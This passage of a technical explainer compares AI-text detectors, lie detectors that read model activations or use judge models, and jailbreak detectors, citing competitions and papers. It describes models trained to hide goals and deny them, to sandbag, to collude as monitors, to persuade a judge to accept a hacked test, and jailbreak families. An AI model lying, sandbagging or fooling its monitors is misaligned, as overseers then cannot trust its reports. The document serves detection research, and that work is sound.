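A low ratio indicates AI text. The default pair is Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, with a threshold of 0.901. The capybara text scores 0.73, so Binoculars flags it correctly despite its unusual words.

Fast-DetectGPT is closely related to Binoculars, but it subtracts the two quantities that Binoculars divides. In their 2026 paper on entropy fluctuations, Wang and colleagues show that the numerator of its formula equals L × (H(p₁, p₂; s) − I_p₂(s)), where p₁ is the sampling model and p₂ is the scoring model. They found that omitting the denominator, σ, changed Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC by at most 0.007.

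A more recent detector, IRM (for "implicit reward model"), omits the cross-entropy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, define its score as

r(s) = log p₂(s) − log p₁(s)

Instruction tuning often rewards a model for responses that people prefer. Under a standard theory of that training, this difference recovers the reward up to scale and a constant, so a high value suggests text that the training encourages. The formula also has the same form as the optimal likelihood ratio from the previous section, with the base model used in place of the distribution of human writing. If p₂ is the source model, the numerator matches the optimal one except that it omits the prompt.

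Suppose only three words can follow "the dog chased the". The base model gives "cat" 50%, "ball" 30% and "moon" 20%, while the instruction-tuned model gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities is 1.28.

| Word that occurs | Surprisal under p₂ | Fast-DetectGPT: H − I | Binoculars: I / H | IRM: log p₂ − log p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.22 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
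| moon | 3.00 | −1.72 | 2.34 | −1.39 |

By all three scores, "cat" is the more machine-like choice. But if the base model gave the same probabilities as the instruction-tuned one, the cross-entropy would drop to 0.61. For "cat", the Fast-DetectGPT difference would then shrink from 1.06 to 0.39, the Binoculars ratio would double to 0.36, and the IRM score would be zero. These detectors therefore depend on their two models assigning different probabilities, and a surrogate pair may not differ enough on another model's text.

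### What surrogates cost the earlier detectors

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT with all nine pairings of three source models and three scoring models. DetectGPT did best when the scoring model had written the text. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B were better surrogates than GPT-J, although GPT-J is larger.

In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao and colleagues tested DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT on text from five open models. DetectGPT averaged 0.955 with the source model and 0.874 with a surrogate, while Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.989 and 0.968. The table leaves out text written by the surrogate, GPT-Neo-2.7B, and adds four models from the paper's appendix. All figures are averages over the same three kinds of text: news, Wikipedia and stories.

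| Source models | DetectGPT, source model | DetectGPT, surrogate | Fast-DetectGPT, source model | Fast-DetectGPT, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | 0.949 | 0.847 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, OPT-13B, Llama-13B, Llama 2-13B | 0.844 | 0.720 | 0.963 | 0.870 |

Fast-DetectGPT's access gain was 0.027 on the first group and 0.093 on the second. Bao and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo's training data overlaps less with that of the second group. The access gain therefore depends on the surrogate as well as the detector, and it is smaller when the surrogate resembles the source model.

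On the first group, Fast-DetectGPT with a surrogate (0.960) beat DetectGPT with the source model (0.949), but the win is less solid than it looks from the averages. DetectGPT was ahead on GPT-2 and OPT-2.7B, and Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Because GPT-J was also Fast-DetectGPT's sampling model, GPT-NeoX was its only win without any access to the source model.

Some early results suggested that access could change the order of detectors. DetectGPT beat likelihood by 0.955 to 0.868 on the five open models when both used the source model, but likelihood beat DetectGPT by 0.936 to 0.822 on ChatGPT's text, where both used surrogates. The source model and the prompting style also differed between these tests, so access may not be the cause. In a closer comparison, replacing GPT-3 with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model for GPT-3's text lowered DetectGPT from 0.85 to 0.775 and likelihood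 only from 0.76 to 0.75.

A surrogate from a stronger family can recover some of the loss. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues used commercial models as surrogates for Fast-DetectGPT and estimated the token probabilities that the APIs leave out. Their simplest method assumes that each missing probability is a constant fraction of the one ranked above it, and chooses the fraction that makes all the probabilities sum to 1. Across text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average AUROC rose from 0.906 with the older open models to 0.954 with GPT-3.5.

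Most of that gain did not come from access to the source model. The largest improvement, from 0.807 to 0.924, was on Gemini's text, which GPT-3.5 did not write. On ChatGPT's text, GPT-3.5 scored 0.977, but so did Babbage, a much smaller OpenAI model. Among open models, three newer surrogates did worse than the older pair, which averaged 0.906. Llama3-8B averaged 0.787, Qwen2.5-7B 0.746 and Phi-2 0.679. The older pair used separate models for sampling and scoring, while each newer model did both, so age may not explain the difference.

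### RelPPR and the 2026 comparison

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons to test a new detector, RelPPR (relative peak prominence rate). RelPPR uses one model and records the entropy of the model's prediction at each position in a text. They expected people to spread information fairly evenly through a text, and language models to concentrate uncertainty at a few turning points, such as the word "however". AI text should therefore have sharper peaks on a graph of entropy against position.

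A peak's prominence is its height above the higher of the two valleys beside it, where each valley is the lowest point before the graph reaches a taller peak or the end of the text. RelPPR is the sum of the prominences divided by the total entropy, and a higher score indicates AI text. Suppose the entropies at five positions are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 1. The peak of 3 rises 1 above the valley of 2, and the peak of 5 rises 4 above the ends, so RelPPR is 5/12, or 0.42. A smoother sequence with the same total, 2, 2.5, 2.3, 3 and 2.2, has prominences of 0.2 and 0.8, so its RelPPR is 0.08.

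The test covered seven datasets: two of news, two of encyclopedia text, and one each of stories, biomedical answers and general-question answers. Five instruction-tuned models wrote the AI texts: OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-35B. Each received a question, a story prompt or the first 30 tokens of a human text, with an instruction such as to continue for about 150 words. The detectors never received these prompts. Most combinations of dataset and source model had 500 pairs of human and AI texts, which Wang and colleagues cut to equal lengths so that detectors could not use length to tell them apart.

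The black-box tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with two billion parameters, as the surrogate. Detectors that need two models used its base and instruction-tuned versions. The white-box tests used the source model instead, along with the source model's base version for detectors that need two. Mistral has no matching base version, so the white-box tests excluded it. The published black-box averages therefore cover five source models, while the white-box averages cover only four. The middle column below gives the black-box averages recomputed for the four shared models.

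| Detector | Surrogate, five source models | Surrogate, four source models | Source model, four source models | Access gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelPPR | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.727 | −0.142 |
| Entropy | 0.812 | 0.805 | 0.740 | −0.065 |
| Likelihood | 0.772 | 0.753 | 0.838 | +0.085 |
| IRM | 0.761 | 0.777 | 0.922 | +0.145 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.900 | +0.331 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 | 0.557 | 0.760 | +0.203 |

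RelPPR ranks first in this table when the detectors use a surrogate model and last when they use the source model. With the source model, IRM and Binoculars take the top two places. Leaving out Mistral makes little difference to RelPPR, but it moves IRM from just below likelihood to just above it.

Some individual results differ from the averages. On the biomedical answers, which were only about 33 tokens long, RelPPR scored 0.563 with the surrogate, compared with 0.703 for entropy. On Qwen3.5-35B's text, RelPPR still beat Binoculars, 0.811 to 0.779, when both had the source model. Fast-DetectGPT's score on Gemma's text fell from 0.693 to 0.466 with access to the source model.

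### A misleading table

Suppose a later paper takes each detector's figure from a different part of this experiment:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.900 |
| RelPPR | 0.871 |

Both figures are genuine, but Binoculars had access to the source model, while RelPPR used a two-billion-parameter surrogate. A teacher who chose Binoculars based on these figures and ran it with the same surrogate could expect about 0.60 on similar texts, compared with 0.87 for RelPPR.

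On the four shared models, Binoculars leads by 0.031. The two ways of splitting a gap from the previous section give very different accounts of that lead:

0.900 − 0.869 = (0.900 − 0.569) + (0.569 − 0.869) = 0.331 − 0.300

0.900 − 0.869 = (0.727 − 0.869) + (0.900 − 0.727) = −0.142 + 0.173

Access to the source model raises Binoculars' score by 0.331 but lowers RelPPR's. Binoculars scores 0.300 below RelPPR without access and 0.173 above it with access, so the better method depends on whether the user has the source model.

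Some comparisons between detectors with different access are still sound because the detector with less access scores higher. For example, RelPPR scored 0.869 with the surrogate, while likelihood scored 0.838 with the source model.

In the experiment, someone who could choose the best detector for their level of access would have averaged 0.869 without the source model and 0.922 with it. This gain of 0.053 is about a sixth of the gain for Binoculars, because the best detector without access was already fairly good.

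### Why the order reverses

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT do badly with the surrogate because the models wrote their texts in response to instructions. Wang and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B continue the same human openings with and without an instruction. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.715 without the instruction and 0.515 with it. On most datasets, the instruction hardly changed the surprisal but lowered the cross-entropy, in some cases because the surrogate's predictions became more certain and in others because its two versions agreed more closely. Either change moves the scores of AI text towards those of human text, as in the example where both models favoured "cat" equally. For stories, the surprisal rose instead.

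Access restores the gap between the source model and its base version. The source model assigns high probabilities to the tokens it generated, and the base version assigns lower ones. Surprisal is then low relative to cross-entropy, which is the pattern Binoculars detects. IRM benefits from the same gap. Its gain from access was largest on the two OLMo models, at 0.260 and 0.294, and was only 0.043 on Qwen3.5-35B, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate.

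Entropy and RelPPR do not use the probability of each token that actually occurred, which is the most useful information the source model provides. Likelihood does use it, and gained 0.085. Wang and colleagues tested a variant that combines peak prominence with surprisal instead of entropy. It scored 0.840 with the source model, more than any other single-model detector.

This explains why RelPPR and entropy gain little from access, but it doesn't explain why they get worse. Entropy probably got worse mostly because the surrogate had suited it unusually well. Wang and colleagues tried nine surrogates on OLMo-3.1-32B's text, and entropy did worse with seven of them than with the source model. The white-box tests also replaced a small base model with much larger instruction-tuned ones, so access was not the only change.

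RelPPR's drop has more to do with the source model. On the same text, it scored 0.744 with the source model, worse than with eight of the nine surrogates. Under the source models, human text tended to have larger entropy peaks than AI text, the opposite of what RelPPR assumes. A model's entropy may be so low throughout its own text that few peaks remain. Anyone who has the source model can still run RelPPR with a small surrogate, so the drop doesn't contradict the rule that more information never makes the best possible detector worse.

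### The surrogate changes the order too

The ranking of detectors can change even when none of them has access to the source model. Wang and colleagues' nine-surrogate test included Falcon-7B, from the model family that Binoculars uses by default. The test also covered the detector DNA-DetectLLM, a variant of Binoculars that adds the surprisal of the most likely token at each position to that of the actual text. The table shows the results on text from OLMo-3.1-32B.

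| Detector | Qwen3.5-2B as surrogate | Falcon-7B as surrogate | Best of nine surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelPPR | 0.887 | 0.602 | 0.887 |
| Entropy | 0.837 | 0.414 | 0.847 |
| Binoculars | 0.521 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.515 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| DNA-DetectLLM | 0.515 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

Changing the surrogate model reverses the detectors' ranking almost as completely as giving them access to the source model does. "Black-box" therefore covers more than one condition, and two black-box results with different surrogates may not be comparable.

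Liu and colleagues found a similar result on the DetectRL benchmark. With a pair of Llama-3.2-1B models, IRM averaged 91.8 and Binoculars 87.7, on a scale that combines AUROC with another accuracy measure. With a pair of Gemma-2-2B models, IRM averaged 77.1 and Binoculars 77.8. With the Gemma pair, IRM still led on tests across subjects, source models and attacks, but it fell far behind on tests of text length and altered human writing.

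A detector's default surrogate can change. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on another text detector, notes that Fast-DetectGPT's code repository now recommends a pair of Llama-3-8B models in place of the original GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B. A table that lists "Fast-DetectGPT" without naming its models could refer to either version. *SPADE* tests Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with three model pairs each, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

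The choice of surrogate matters even more because these papers rank their own detectors. Wang and colleagues proposed RelPPR, and their main black-box comparison uses the surrogate with which it scored highest on OLMo's text. There is no sign that they chose it for that reason. RelPPR came first with seven of the nine surrogates, and they also published the white-box results in which it loses. But its lead over Binoculars on OLMo's text is 0.366 when both use Qwen3.5-2B and only 0.060 when each uses its best surrogate. Even the smaller lead may not hold on other texts, because choosing each detector's best surrogate by its score requires knowing which test texts were AI-written.

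## Do lie detectors that read a model's internals beat those that read only its text?

A lie detector with white-box access can read the target model's activations, which may differ between a lie and an honest answer even when the words do not. A competition in July 2026 tested how much this access helps. The organisers' probes did worse on average than a small judge, a second language model that reads the conversation and rates whether the answer is a lie. One team raised a good judge's AUROC by about 0.02 by adding internal signals.

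In this research, a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be whatever it asserts consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. The definition comes from Liars' Bench, a test collection (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). So a model that always names the wrong capital for a country is mistaken rather than lying.

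### How a probe scores an answer

At each layer, a token's activations form a list of several thousand numbers. Training a probe means finding a direction in that space along which lies and honest answers differ. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt a probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. The recipe has five steps:

1. Place the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive.
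2. Cut the last five words off each statement and record the activations at the last five remaining tokens, at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over the answer's tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

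Because the statements are the same in both groups, the classifier has to rely on what the instruction changed inside the model. The simplest version uses two averages. If v_D is the average activation of the deceptive examples and v_H is the average of the honest ones, then a new activation z has the score

s(z) = z · d / ‖d‖, where d = v_D − v_H

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 6) for deceptive examples and (1, 2) for honest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The deceptive average scores 7.2 and the honest average 2.2. A new answer with activation (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is closer to the deceptive average.

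Reading the activations takes almost no extra compute, because the target model has already computed them. Other probes require a follow-up question first. For their own version, the Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its "yes" or "no". They trained it on answers about which country a city is in, from models instructed to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

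### How a judge model scores an answer

A judge model needs no training examples. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave the judge a transcript, asked it whether the assistant was lying, and had it finish with a score from 1 to 100. Other judges choose between two letters, one for "honest" and one for "deceptive", and the detector uses the probabilities of those letters as its score.

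Hopkins and colleagues found that models of every size were better at detecting lies when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. The lies came from open models in 12 settings, including flattery, faked incompetence and false explanations of the model's own reasoning.

The size of the judge matters more. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie, and smaller models performed close to chance. A judge's result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

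Training a judge on labelled lies helped mainly with the types of lie it was trained on. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma as a judge on half of the lie types, and its AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting alone.

### The 2025 probe results

Apollo Research's probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of chat responses unrelated to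 deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence. The scores also don't show how much the activations contributed, since a good judge might catch many of the same lies from the text alone.

The false-alarm rate applies to ordinary chat. Honest answers about a suspicious trade may score higher than answers to everyday requests, and so be flagged more often. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that would flag 1% of the honest answers in each test set. None of the six detectors they tested this way, on four models, caught more than 47% of the lies.

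Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the published code set the threshold. A probe scores each answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across the harmless answers. The code instead took the 99th percentile of all the token scores from those answers pooled together. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%, so the correct threshold must be higher than the original, which had allowed more than 1% false alarms. The error doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

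A larger problem is that probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on paired instructions performed near chance on most of the datasets at the 1% threshold, and that a judge model was the strongest detector overall.

### The rules of Aletheia's Quest

*Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a competition announcement from Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), invited teams to build lie detectors with black-box and white-box access to a set of language models. Cadenza Labs studies lie detection, and NDIF hosts large open models for researchers. Nine independent teams prepared the datasets. The final ranking used each detector's average AUROC on hidden test sets.

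EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group that took part, published an account of the rules and its own entries. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The organisers ranked the black-box and white-box tracks separately.

| Resource | Black-box track | White-box track |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Further questions to the target model | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, and its token probabilities | Yes | Yes |
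| The target model's activations and token probabilities | No | Yes |
| Internet or outside APIs | No | No |
| Time for each dataset of 400 answers | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

These rules hold constant most of what usually differs between a probe and a judge. In particular, nobody could gain an advantage by using a bigger judge. The target models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families, with 27 billion to 120 billion parameters, so the judge was always much smaller than the model it judged. Some targets were fine-tuned versions with their own styles of lying, such as a version of Gemma that claimed Somalia was a type of pasta.

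The first week showed why the limit on judges was necessary. A team called yy submitted a black-box detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Balanced accuracy, the ranking metric for the first three weeks, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. EleutherAI's entry scored 0.71, and yy's beat every white-box entry submitted that week. The organisers later disqualified yy's detector for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. In a comparison without that rule, readers could have mistaken its score for evidence that detectors work better from text than from internals.

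The track names describe what a detector was allowed to use, which may be more than it used. For example, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads activations from the 9B judge but none from the target model. It is white-box only with respect to the judge, so we can't use its score to measure how much access to the target model's internals helps.

### The judge against the probes

During the competition, teams could test their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The organisers supplied baselines for both tracks. The table gives AUROCs for the judge and the three white-box baselines, averaged over the three model families.

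| Baseline | Access | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Mean probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Follow-up probe | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |

The judge beat the best probe by 0.114 on average, but nearly all of that came from Iris, where the lies were easy to spot. On Notus, both were close to chance. The probes' results also varied widely between models. On Iris, the follow-up probe scored 0.989 for Qwen, better than the judge's 0.964, but only 0.479 for Nemotron.

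A win for the detector with less access usually reflects well on its method, but here the judge had a language model's knowledge of the world, which the probes, working from activations, lacked. EleutherAI suspects that most of the lies contradicted well-known facts, which a judge can check from memory. The result does show that a contestant with white-box access would have done better to run the supplied judge than any of the supplied probes.

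### What the internals added

EleutherAI's black-box entry broke the judge's work into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the target model's final reply. It then rewrote that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without hedging or filler. Finally, it classified the reply as honest or deceptive, counting a mostly correct reply as deceptive if it contained one confident false claim. EleutherAI ran this last step twice, with the two options in opposite orders, because the order can affect a model's choice.

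For the white-box track, the team kept this method and added two internal signals. For the main one, they showed the target model its own conversation, as if for an audit, and asked it whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector compared the model's probabilities of answering "no" and "yes" and gave the result the same weight as the judge's score.

The second signal was a probe trained on cases in which a model had been told to lie. Its direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it lied as told and when it answered honestly anyway. The detector used the probe only if the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

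| Target model | Iris, black-box | Iris, white-box | Notus, black-box | Notus, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.871 |

The black-box entry averages 0.926. The white-box entry adds internal signals to the same detector and averages 0.945. The difference of 0.019 is close to the gain from access to the model's internals, but some of it may come from asking the target model about its own reply rather than from reading the probabilities. The black-box rules also allowed teams to ask that question and use the written answer.

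About half of the total improvement came from Qwen on Notus. EleutherAI found that Qwen was good at judging its own conversations when they were presented as another model's, but Gemma and Nemotron were not. This suggests that the value of access depends on how well the target model can judge its own conversations.

For Nemotron on Notus, the score fell from 0.923 to 0.905. Adding a weak signal with the same weight as a strong one can make a detector worse, as in the earlier worked example with an irrelevant internal signal. The drop could also be chance, since an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.014 if half of the 400 answers were lies. Testing both detectors on the same answers does make the comparison somewhat more precise.

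The white-box entry had a larger lead in balanced accuracy, 0.890 to 0.832. For Nemotron on Notus, it scored 0.850 against the black-box entry's 0.762, even though the black-box entry ranked the answers slightly better, as measured by AUROC. The black-box entry had a worse threshold there, so part of the larger lead probably reflects where the team set its thresholds.

On the last day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, with an AUROC of about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track, again a gap of about 0.02. SAIN's detector used a fine-tuned model, extensive prompting and a single pass over each conversation, and it needed only about 15 minutes.

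These are all validation scores, and teams had weeks to adjust their detectors to the two validation sets, while the final ranking used ten hidden datasets. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of the white-box track scored the target model's own judgement of its transcript, much like EleutherAI's main internal signal. The detector Al Zami and colleagues built, which adds two directions in activation space, would have come 16th of 30, behind a probe trained on labelled examples.

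The winning method used white-box access to get a better judge. The target models had at least three times as many parameters as the 9B judge, and Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest that larger models usually judge better. So some of the benefit of access in this competition may come from better judging, which a larger outside judge could also provide.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

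When a model outputs "I don't know", the text alone can't show whether the reply is a lie. Reading activations should help most in such cases, because a lie and an honest reply differ in whether the model has the information.

EleutherAI built a test of this kind. The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The team paired each of these 120 questions with the same apology for not knowing the answer. The apology was a lie for the 60 questions the model could answer and honest for the rest.

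Three judge models still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, because language models learn from much of the same text and tend to answer the same questions correctly. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question correctly predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.82, whether Gemma was lying. When EleutherAI made comparisons only among questions the judge could answer, or only among those it could not, the judges' performance was indistinguishable from chance.

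A judge model uses its own knowledge as well as the transcript. It works well when that knowledge matches the target model's, but EleutherAI notes that fine-tuning or removing training data could break the match. This may explain the result on the hardest dataset in Liars' Bench, where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions even though they have been shown to know them. The judge could not detect these lies.

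Ordinary probes also performed poorly on these denials. The standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which means it usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than actual lies. Yet 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial would score 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe with a similar score might have learned only to recognise denials.

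Al Zami and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut. They chose 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, and inserted the same denials after both kinds. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a "knowledge direction" and tested it on real answers with identical wording. For Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer."

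The direction separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. These activations can therefore reveal something the reply doesn't, though not reliably. The test also doesn't completely isolate knowledge, because the lies and honest denials still follow different questions.

### The case for internals and the case for judges

The Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that reading internals is the more promising approach. The team's argument starts from the problem that a judge powerful enough to monitor an advanced model may itself be untrustworthy, while a weaker one may be easy to fool.

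The team built two models, one to demonstrate each danger. The first rated the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but approved its own when they contained help with bioweapons, even though nothing labelled them as its own. The second wrote a program that worked only for the one test case it had been given. It also wrote an argument that persuaded a small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, that this was acceptable, even though the team had explicitly warned the judge about this trick.

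A third model had a secret goal of using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and it denied having this goal unless given a password. If a model always hides its goal this well, its answers may contain no evidence for a judge to find. A probe might still find the goal in the activations, and a linear probe has no motive to collude with the model.

FAR.AI's team acknowledges that a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, or pick out the wrong feature and fail on new kinds of lie. Judges may generalise better because they start with broad knowledge of the world.

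EleutherAI's experience supports that concession. The team trained more than ten probes during the competition, and many that did well on development data fell to chance or below on the validation sets. It later tested five probes across a wide range of deception datasets. On at least one dataset, each probe rated lies as less deceptive than honest answers, by more than chance would explain. Text-only judging worked much better than the team had expected.

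But EleutherAI doesn't think lie detection can be solved robustly without access to the model's internals. The competition's lies were mostly factual claims that a small judge could check. In long projects, a model might instead mislead people by leaving things out or deliberately misjudging evidence. It is unclear how a judge weaker than the target model would notice this.

Cooney and colleagues ran tests that come closer to the hidden goals that concern FAR.AI. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to keep secrets, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of underperforming at maths. The models mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. If probes could reliably read a model's beliefs from its internals, they should do well on these tests.

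The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies that the base models told when instructed to 0.52 on the trained lies, where guessing would give 0.50. The Did-You-Lie probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but thresholds set on ordinary chat no longer worked well.

A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.82 on the same trained lies, but it had the advantage of reading the reasoning in which the models mentioned their secrets. Cooney and colleagues had also removed cases where the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, and they describe the judge's result as partly an artefact of this selection. A judge that saw only the final answers would have had much less evidence.

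*Telling FIBS* reports that a newer probe did better on these models, with a median AUROC of 0.94 across seven kinds of secret-keeping model, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The newer probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, while the older one was trained only on questions about cities. On the maths models, however, the newer probe scored about 0.04 lower.

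The test conditions also differed. The newer result covers only one of the two Qwen models, and the probe read activations from the written reasoning as well as the answer. The result also includes only lies that a monitor had already flagged by reading that reasoning, so it can't show whether the probe would catch a secret that the model never wrote down.

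## What happens when a detector has already seen the attacks it is tested on?

Test attacks can reach a detector through its training labels, its reference examples, the choice of settings such as which layer to read, and threshold tuning. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) raised one jailbreak detector's catch rate on a family of attacks from 0.2% to 100% by including examples of that family in its reference prompts.

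### Image detectors that trained on attacks

The Mahalanobis and LID detectors, two well-known detectors of adversarial images from 2018, had privileged access both to the layers of the attacked classifier and to labelled examples of attacks, which they used for training.

At each layer, the Mahalanobis detector treats the activations of each class of image as a bell-shaped cloud. It scores a new image by how close it lies to the nearest cloud, allowing for the cloud's spread in each direction. If M₁ is the score from the first layer and M_L the score from the last, the final score is

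w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_L M_L

Computing every M requires only clean images, but the weights w came from a logistic regression trained on both clean and attacked images. The LID detector has the same design, but its layer score estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The estimate uses an image's 20 nearest neighbours.

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, rebuilt both detectors without attack data. They kept the layer scores but replaced the logistic regression with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean examples and flags anything outside it. They compared the results with DeepRP, their own detector, which also needs only clean images. DeepRP projects an image's activations into several random low-dimensional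 spaces and checks whether the nearest class stays the same.

Across two datasets, three networks and six attacks, the rebuilt Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.603, and the rebuilt LID detector had one between 0.299 and 0.795. Guessing would score 0.5. DeepRP scored between 0.915 and 0.975.

We can't conclude from these scores that the older detectors owed their success to the attack examples, because Drenkow and colleagues did not run the original versions on the same images. They also cut the clean data to about 400 images, and they blame most of the poor performance on that. In a second test, they supplied ten times as many clean images, still without any attacks. The table averages the AUROCs over two networks and the five attacks that appear in both tests.

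| Detector, without attack data | Small clean set | Ten times more clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.558 | 0.869 |
| LID | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| DeepRP | 0.954 | 0.960 |

The Mahalanobis detector evidently needed more clean data, and it can work fairly well without attack examples. The LID detector stayed near chance on everything except random noise. It may have depended more on attack examples, or the one-class classifier may have been a poor fit for its scores. The rebuild sometimes failed. On one network, the Mahalanobis detector scored exactly 0.500 against every attack in both datasets, as it would if it gave every image the same score.

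The detector in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022), by contrast, has no access to the attacked classifier's outputs or parameters but does train on attacks. This small three-layer network learns to respond weakly to natural images and strongly to attacked ones. Its training attacks came from running PGD, a method that follows a classifier's gradients in small steps, against a different network from the one the detector would protect.

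On the CIFAR-100 image set, the detector scored about 0.98 against most other gradient-based attacks, including attacks generated on networks that were not used in its training. It scored 0.74 to 0.80 against four stronger methods, C&W, Square, APGD and AutoAttack, and 0.50 against FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Moitra and colleagues explain that such small changes barely affect the detector's response. Training on PGD therefore helped the detector catch attacks that disturb an image in a similar way, but not FAB.

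Moitra and colleagues also used PGD attacks to choose this detector's settings, comparing several target response levels and thresholds by their scores on those attacks. The final test includes PGD as well. The reported scores changed with the threshold, but a true AUROC does not depend on one, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of Drenkow and colleagues.

### Reference prompts

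Some detectors compare each new item with a stored set of examples. That set can include attacks even if no one describes the detector as trained on them.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a target model's internals. The target models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, and GradSafe does the same with gradients. HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and the fourth detector is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. The baseline was a perplexity filter, which flags improbable wording.

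The test covered twelve jailbreak families. Some add a strange-looking suffix to a harmful request, and others translate it into Zulu, break it into harmless-looking parts, wrap it in an evolved template or rephrase it persuasively. The attackers did not adapt their prompts to the detectors.

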